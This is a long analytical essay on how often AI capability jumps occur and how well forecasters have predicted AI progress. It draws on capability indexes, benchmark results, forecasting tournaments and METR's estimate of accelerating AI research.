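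This base rate is hard to apply to AI mainly because it counts only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so a model would have to multiply the horizon by more than 100,000 to be counted. A jump worth five months of progress would be far too small to count, but it could easily take a model past a capability threshold.

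### How far Claude Mythos Preview was above trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave access only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, introduced Anthropic's own version of the ECI. This index combines Epoch AI's public data with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and covers about 300 models. Its scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

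Anthropic later fitted a straight line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At that rate, the gap equals about five months of progress.

The uncertainty is large. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) put Mythos Preview at 158.9 points, with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. If the old trend line was 5.8 points below the central estimate, that interval puts the model three to nine months ahead of the line. Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, that procedure gives a spread half as wide as the usual sampling error, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left few that could measure its score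 precisely.

The jump seems to have been somewhat larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the ECI method. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of a straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

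The intervals for cyber and general capability overlap, so the difference between five months and seven may not be real. The two estimates also use different trends and share some weaknesses, including a shortage of hard tests. But both put Mythos Preview several months ahead of trend.

### Why the slope ratio depends on the breakpoint

Anthropic also looked for a change in the pace of progress. It split its history at an earlier model, the breakpoint, and fitted one line before it and another after it. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and the slope ratio (the later slope divided by the earlier one) ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

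A one-off jump can produce ratios like these even if the underlying pace never changes. Suppose that a model arrives T months after the breakpoint and is J months ahead of trend. The index has gained T + J months' worth of progress in T months, so

slope ratio = (T + J) / T = 1 + J/T

The ratio therefore gets larger as the breakpoint gets closer to the jump. The table applies this to a jump of 5.1 months.

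| Breakpoint | Months before Mythos Preview | Ratio from a one-off jump | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.86 |

The match is rough because Anthropic fitted lines to several models instead of joining two points. In that fit, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, and from 15.5 to 28.8 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. A forecaster who took 67.4 points a year as the new pace would have relied on two models released two months apart.

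In April, the ratios could not show whether progress had sped up or had jumped once. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the trend would continue. A lasting acceleration would keep the ratio high, but if progress returned to its old pace after a jump, the ratio would fall as T grew. A one-off jump of 5.1 months would give a ratio of about 1.7 by September, seven months after Opus 4.6.

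### Rival explanations of the jump

Size is one possible cause. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its being larger than the Opus models. On this view, Anthropic got the benefit of moving up a size class all at once, while its Opus models stayed on the old trend. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models. Such a delay gives a developer more time to improve the model, but it also moves the model to a later date, when the trend line is higher.

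Anthropic gives a different explanation. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It gave some external reviewers more detail but published very little, so other readers cannot check the claim. The two explanations are compatible, because a developer can combine a larger model with better methods.

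Some observers doubted that there had been much of a jump, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar results. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before training was complete, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated.

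Saturation can hide a very large gap between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares three models on tests involving known software flaws, with the models' safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, success rate | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench, score out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox test, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
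| Firefox test, full success | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by only about four percentage points on CyberGym, but by 62 on the strict version of the Firefox test. Neither figure alone measures the jump well. CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated, has little room left for higher scores. The strict Firefox test counts only full successes, which can exaggerate a gain. When partial successes also count, the gap shrinks to 18 points. An index that combines many tests reduces this problem, but its result still depends on which tests its makers include.

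Higher spending is another explanation, but it applies only to the search for new flaws. After Anthropic gave its partners access, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a more capable model, but it could also reflect more searching, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

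The experience of curl's maintainers supports the second possibility. They had already checked curl, a widely used code library, with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One heavily checked library is not a fair sample of all software, but it shows that a count of discoveries is a poor measure of a model's ability. Epoch AI concluded that the jump was clear in exploiting flaws and uncertain in finding them. Higher spending does not explain the seven-month lead on the cyber index, which uses benchmark scores, not these counts.

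### Where later models landed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 and competitors from OpenAI and Google on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). On Anthropic's index, it was one point above the earlier trend line, which is within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 was also on trend in May. It scored 155.5 on a smaller set of tests, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

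These two models show that the jump did not immediately spread to all of Anthropic's models. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because Anthropic released both as less capable models than Mythos Preview. The company's strongest models are a better test of that pace.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Position relative to the line before Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 5.8 points above |
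| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | On trend |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Above, much like the Mythos models |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Above, by about as much as the other Mythos models |

Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview. The two announcements were nine weeks apart, and the old slope of 13.6 points a year would have added 2.3 points in that time. The steeper slopes from Anthropic's April analysis, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, would have added about 5 and 12 points, respectively.

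Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a similar result. The model scored 162.0, compared with 159.5 for Mythos 5. (Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds data, which lowered Mythos 5's score, so only scores from the same calculation are comparable.) The score rose 2.5 points in twelve weeks, while the old slope would have added about 3.1 and a slope of 28.8 points a year would have added 6.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was probably a one-time event that raised the whole trend line.

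These results also make it less likely that Mythos Preview's high score was luck. If favourable noise had produced it, the next models in the series should have fallen back towards the old trend line, but they stayed about as far above it. This check is only partly independent, because the models are closely related and took many of the same tests.

Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as the first in the Opus class to score above the trend. It scored 162.1, which Anthropic could not distinguish statistically from Mythos 5's 161.3. If the lead had come only from a larger size class, the Opus models should have stayed on the old trend. The research behind Mythos Preview may have taken a few months to reach the Opus class, or Anthropic may have made the Opus models larger, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

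The index supports a one-off jump in April followed by ordinary progress over the summer, but it does not rule out a faster pace since then. Few of its benchmarks are difficult enough for the newest models, so it may not register a lasting acceleration well. The interval for Mythos 5.1, 158.2 to 169.0, extends about four points below the estimate and seven above it. In September, Anthropic said that it was seeing early signs of potential acceleration and would have trouble measuring very recent changes. In October, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice its earlier rate, although with a wide range.

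### A rough estimate of frequency

To estimate how often jumps happen, forecasters have to count the ordinary releases too. Anthropic's index gives a small sample of 14 models, eight record-setting ones up to Opus 4.6 and the six later ones in the table. If a release counts as a jump when it raises Anthropic's lead over the old line by at least three months of progress, or 3.4 points, Mythos Preview is the only clear case. Anthropic does not report how far each of the eight earlier models was from the line, but it describes their trend as steady.

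One jump in 14 releases is a frequency of about 7%. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 34%. Jumps could therefore be so rare that a forecaster might never see another, or they could occur in about one of every three releases.

The frequency also depends on how forecasters define a release. Opus 5 did not advance Anthropic's best score by much, but it was a jump for the Opus class. Opus 4.8 was on the old line in May, and Opus 5 was roughly five points above that line in July, according to the reported scores. Counting Opus 5 doubles the frequency to 14%, with an interval of about 2% to 43%. A company that uses only Opus models would count it, but a developer that tracks its most capable model would not.

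Selection probably makes both estimates too high. Anthropic began publishing the index with Mythos Preview, so the sample exists partly because of the jump. Anthropic's best score did not jump again in the next five releases. The count also leaves out earlier models that set no record, and those are the least likely to have jumped. But a line fitted to eight models absorbs some of their scatter, which could hide a smaller jump.

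Including other developers' models could raise or lower the estimate. GPT-5 produced no very large jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index, so whether it counts depends on the cutoff, and its interval extends well to either side. Epoch AI's earlier study of acceleration also found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Adding only these memorable cases would repeat AI Impacts' selection problem, because people forget several releases for each one they remember as a leap. A fair count would need an index score for every major release by every leading developer, and a cutoff chosen before seeing the results.

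Until someone makes such a count, a reasonable working estimate is that 5% to 15% of frontier releases will show a jump of three months or more. The range reflects the two ways of counting Opus 5 and a small allowance for selection. It is a judgement, and the statistical uncertainty is much wider. The estimate is for general capability. A developer that tracks ten separate skills has more chances to see a jump in at least one, although a single advance may raise several together.

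The chance of a jump in a given year depends on whether jumps occur at a steady rate per release or over time. Anthropic published index scores for six models between April and September, a rate of about a dozen a year. If each release had an independent 7% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 59%. But the index contains only one clear jump in about two and a half years, starting with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. If jumps come from research advances that arrive at a steady rate, that implies a chance of about 33% in any year, however many models the company releases. The 33% estimate may be closer for models that share most of their training, such as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, because a minor update gives a new method little opportunity to produce a jump.

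## How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened. Most of the forecasts of test scores were too low. Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests were sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and some prominent forecasts of very fast progress were too high.

### Test scores

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast near-term events and long-run dangers. Some were experts in fields such as AI or biosecurity. Others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table uses figures from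 the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to four AI results that did occur.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
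| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So general pessimism about technology does not explain their low AI forecasts.

Forecasters underpredicted AI progress partly because it sped up after they made their forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, well after the tournament. A forecaster who had correctly extended the 2022 pace would still have been about a year of progress short by mid-2025. The speedup helps explain the Olympiad result, which also followed a one-time jump from reasoning models. But the experts had the same public evidence as the superforecasters and gave every result two to four times as much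 probability, so much of the superforecasters' error looks like a failure to extrapolate far enough.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. On FrontierMath, most of the panel expected even less than Todd, whose forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was far too low. By September 2026, the best score was 94%, close to the 97% Todd had expected for 2030. A survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, showed that a better forecast was possible. Its median respondent predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Most of the panel answered months later, yet predicted less than 40% for the end of 2026. They under-extrapolated the existing trend, and their error grew when progress sped up in 2026. Measured in log-odds, the rise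 from 40.7% to 94% in the first nine months of that year was four times the rise during the whole of 2025.

The panel's forecasts were also far too low for the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast of the score was clearly wrong, but the result is much weaker evidence of a jump in ability because the set had so few problems. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that there were only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% interval for the model's true success rate therefore runs from about 12% to 62%.

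Forecasts about unsolved mathematics missed by decades. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and those that need a new idea. In 2024 forecasters had almost no record of AI solving open problems, so they had no trend to extend. Measured by open problems solved, the result was a capability jump, although FrontierMath scores had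 been rising quickly in the meantime.

### Time horizons

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Over the 8.4 months to the end of December, the old doubling time of seven months gives

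1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

which is almost exactly the panel's forecast. The recent pace implied much more. In the same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time at four to four and a half months, and four months gives 6.4 hours. The panel had in effect missed a change of slope that other forecasters had already noticed.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a jump that put it several months ahead of trend. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so panellists could have known that a stronger system had yet to be measured, but they could not have known METR's result.

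Experts also gave a 50% chance that some model would reach eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from the experts' median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 requires only 1.2 doublings in four years, or one about every 39 months. Even with a seven-month doubling time, it would take less than nine months. The two expert medians may reflect different people's answers, but no trend in METR's data is nearly as slow as one doubling every 39 months, so the experts' forecasts under-extrapolated.

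### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest respondents did much better on most benchmarks. The 421 respondents were mostly recruited through social media and the newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports them. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added some weeks after the survey opened.

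| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

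The largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, where respondents predicted only about half of the gain in log-odds. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents remarked that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because that would attract scrutiny. This second mistake was about disclosure, so a better forecast of ability would not have fixed it.

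On SWE-bench Verified, respondents predicted about twice the gain that occurred. They had good reasons to expect a large gain, since developers train hard for this test and scores often rise quickly in the middle of the range. But by Epoch AI's count, only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more problems than all of those models had between them.

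### Biological risk in tests and in the laboratory

The AI Digest survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium during 2025, a 65% chance of the same rise for autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three increases happened.

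Events with a 30% probability happen often, so this result alone is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. Their reasons are more informative. OpenAI's high level required a model either to help an expert create a new kind of threat or to give substantial help to someone with basic training. Many respondents doubted that models would create new kinds of threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They were wrong to expect little help for novices, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition. The company also decides the risk level itself, which makes it a less exact outcome than a benchmark score.

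Forecasters made a much larger error in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of expert opinion on biological weapons. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

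The median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. By the respondents' own estimates, this fivefold increase in risk came at least five years earlier than they expected.

This miss is hard to classify because the respondents had no published series of scores on the test. They may have underestimated what models could already do, in which case even a perfect forecast of the pace of progress would have started from too low a level. Of the three kinds of miss, under-extrapolation fits best, since general capability was rising and the respondents expected this skill to lag years behind it. But a jump specific to virology could have produced the same result.

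Forecasts of practical laboratory work erred in the opposite direction. In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report these predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

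| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial could not detect a small benefit from AI. But even the upper end of a 95% interval for the AI group is about 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. Chance could explain the error in the forecast for the group without AI. Forecasters therefore erred mostly by overestimating how much the models would help.

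Forecasters underestimated AI on a virology test and overestimated it in a laboratory in the same year, probably because a model can give good advice on an experiment long before a novice can carry it out. Models may therefore cross developers' thresholds based on test scores sooner than experts expect, while the practical danger may come later.

After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their predictions. They now expect 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures are very close to one result from mid-2025 models, and a capability jump could make them far too low.

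### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each measure of progress with the scenario and found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

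The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. The average over the individual predictions was 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Progress on SWE-bench Verified fell furthest behind. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The time horizon was either on schedule or at 66% of the expected pace, depending on which forecast is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the group's own model.

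*AI 2027* mainly erred by predicting too steep a slope, the reverse of under-extrapolation. By September 2026, overall progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but the scenario was no longer ahead on every measure. Todd notes that it had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by then, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. *AI 2027* was meant to describe the single most likely course of events. When a forecaster thinks long delays are possible, the most likely date comes before the median one, so such a scenario will usually predict events too early.

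Naam found a much larger gap by comparing forecasts with real work inside companies. For 1 September 2026, an extrapolation from ECI scores gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the two companies' horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models instead of the best available ones, the gap fell to factors of 33 and 41. The *AI 2027* scenario was too high by factors of 111 and 114.

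Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of 3.1 hours in April. If that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about eight hours by September, less than a third of the figure Naam used. The 80% standard also makes real work look harder. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than one in five is impossible, it has no 80% horizon. These corrections probably don't explain the whole gap, though. As in the wet-lab trial, people who forecast practical results from test scores expected too much.

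### What METR estimated about Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most important recent test of quantitative forecasts, but its result is itself an uncertain estimate. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The central measurement compares how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

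| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

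The figure of 1.9 also includes the jump at Mythos Preview, which was equal to about five months of progress. If the pace had otherwise stayed the same, that jump would have raised the average rate over the twelve months to 1.4 times the earlier rate. A line fitted to evenly spaced models, with the jump in the middle, would be about 1.6 times as steep as before. So 1.9 is weaker evidence of a lasting change of slope than it first appears. Mowshowitz accepts that a single step at Mythos Preview could explain the results for the public models alone, but argues that it can't once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

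METR then tried to separate the effect of AI from other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

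Cotra worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress, which comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

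Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such self-reports may be too optimistic. The calculation also depends on its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, the same increase in discovery would need only about three to five times as much labour.

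METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the recent past. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with internal data, it was hard to tell how fast AI was progressing at the time.

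### The AI Futures Model's 4%

The AI Futures Project also maintains the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. METR published its assessment less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which matches attributing 80% of the extra pace to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

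If METR's central estimate is right, the model missed a change in slope, and its upper tail was probably too thin. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

But the outcome is much less certain than an exam score. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, at the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.24 times, which is within the range Greenblatt expected. The group's previous forecasts were also evidence, so unless there is good reason to discard them, a forecaster should settle on a figure somewhat below 1.7.

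Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027. When they keep only the simulated futures that match a speed-up of 1.7 times in November, the median date is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May makes the forecast later. Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the filtered model. But they say METR's report influenced the change more than any other single factor, and an error in its estimate would affect several of these methods.

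### No change, base rates and old figures

Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that move slowly. Staying close to the present value works well on such questions but leads to large errors on a fast-moving AI benchmark. Extending the trend is a better default, because it did well across the tournament and corrects the tendency to extrapolate too little.

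Superforecasters seem to give more weight to base rates than experts do. They put less probability than experts on all four AI results in the tournament, and did worse. In the wet-lab trial, they predicted the lowest success rates and came closest to the truth. The same caution would explain both results. Across the tournament's short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters' caution about AI may be weakening, since in spring 2026 they expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than experts did.

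Forecasts based on out-of-date figures can look like anchoring. The AI Digest respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on data from August 2024. Epoch AI later put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Respondents predicted 3.4-fold growth from the figure they saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, removing almost half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

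### Why the median of a crowd stays near the trend

Most of these studies report the median forecast, partly because it is usually more accurate than a single person's. In the tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But taking the median can also further shrink forecasts that people have already shrunk.

Suppose that each forecaster starts from the trend value μ and has one private piece of evidence xᵢ about a model's true capability θ. The errors in the evidence are independent. Each person reports the best estimate from the earlier formula, Bμ + (1 − B)xᵢ. In a large crowd the errors cancel out, so the median report is

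Bμ + (1 − B)θ

The median forecast is too low by B times the model's distance above trend, however many people take part. Someone who saw all the forecasters' evidence would give the trend a weight of σ²/(σ² + nτ²), where n is the number of forecasters. With σ = τ = 1 and 100 forecasters, that weight is about 1%, while the crowd's median gives the trend 50%. For a model three units above trend, the median forecast is 1.5, while a forecast based on the combined evidence would be 2.97.

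Averaging forecasts pulls the result too far toward the trend, and this effect is largest when the forecasters have different information. If they all look at the same benchmark scores, a hundred forecasters have no more evidence than one, and the amount of shrinkage that is right for one forecaster is also right for the average. AI forecasters rely heavily on the same published results, so averaging probably explains only part of their underprediction.

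A median also hides disagreement about jumps. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that the invented index will pass 105 next month. Sixty say 1%, 25 say 10% and 15 say 50%. The median is 1%, but the average is 10.6%. The median would stay at 1% even if the last 15 people had said 100%.

In the expert panel, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. A minority is not always right, though. In the wet-lab trial, the virologists' median forecast of 40% was even further from the result than the overall median of 27%.

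### Few questions, and correlated ones

Experts gave the tournament's four AI results higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but the size of their advantage depends on how closely the results were linked. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would put the chance of all four at about one in 500 by the experts' figures and one in 32,000 by the superforecasters', a ratio of about 65. But a general rise in capability probably contributed to all of them. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold. Experts put that at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of less than four.

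The same problem affects any set of AI benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated. When n forecast errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.7, five benchmarks count as about 1.3 independent ones, and 50 count as only 1.4. More benchmarks from the same year therefore add very little evidence about whether forecasters are biased. Forecasts from years with different rates of progress would add much more.

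Most of the outcomes here come from 2025 and 2026, when AI progress was unusually fast. Judging forecasters only on such a period introduces the conditional bias described earlier, and a slow period would have made many of the same people look too optimistic. The AI Digest survey avoids one form of selection because its organisers chose all the questions before anyone knew the answers. Of its five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were clearly too low and one was too high.

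The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

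## Forecasting and scoring rare large jumps

Most forecasts that missed AI's recent gains were single figures or narrow ranges around a trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Forecasters can still state how likely a jump is and how large it might be, even if they don't know when it will come.

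### Adding a jump term to the trend

Let D be how far a new release lands above the trend, in months of trend progress. A mixture forecast gives D the probability density

f(D) = (1 − p) × normal(D; 0, s) + p × j(D)

Here p is the chance that the release is a jump, s is the usual scatter around the trend, and j is the distribution of jump sizes. Different data determine each part.

| Part | Data that determine it | How well AI data do so |
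|---|---|---|
| Trend and s | Ordinary releases | Fairly well: a dozen or so give s to within about 20% |
| p | The number of jumps among all releases, with a cutoff chosen in advance | Poorly |
| j | The sizes of past jumps | Hardly at all |

Suppose s is one month and p is 10%, within the 5% to 15% range estimated earlier. Suppose also that every jump is worth at least three months, and that the excess over three months is exponentially distributed with a mean of three months.

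| | Trend and scatter only | With the jump term |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 months | 0.1 months |
| 95th percentile | 1.6 months | 5.1 months |
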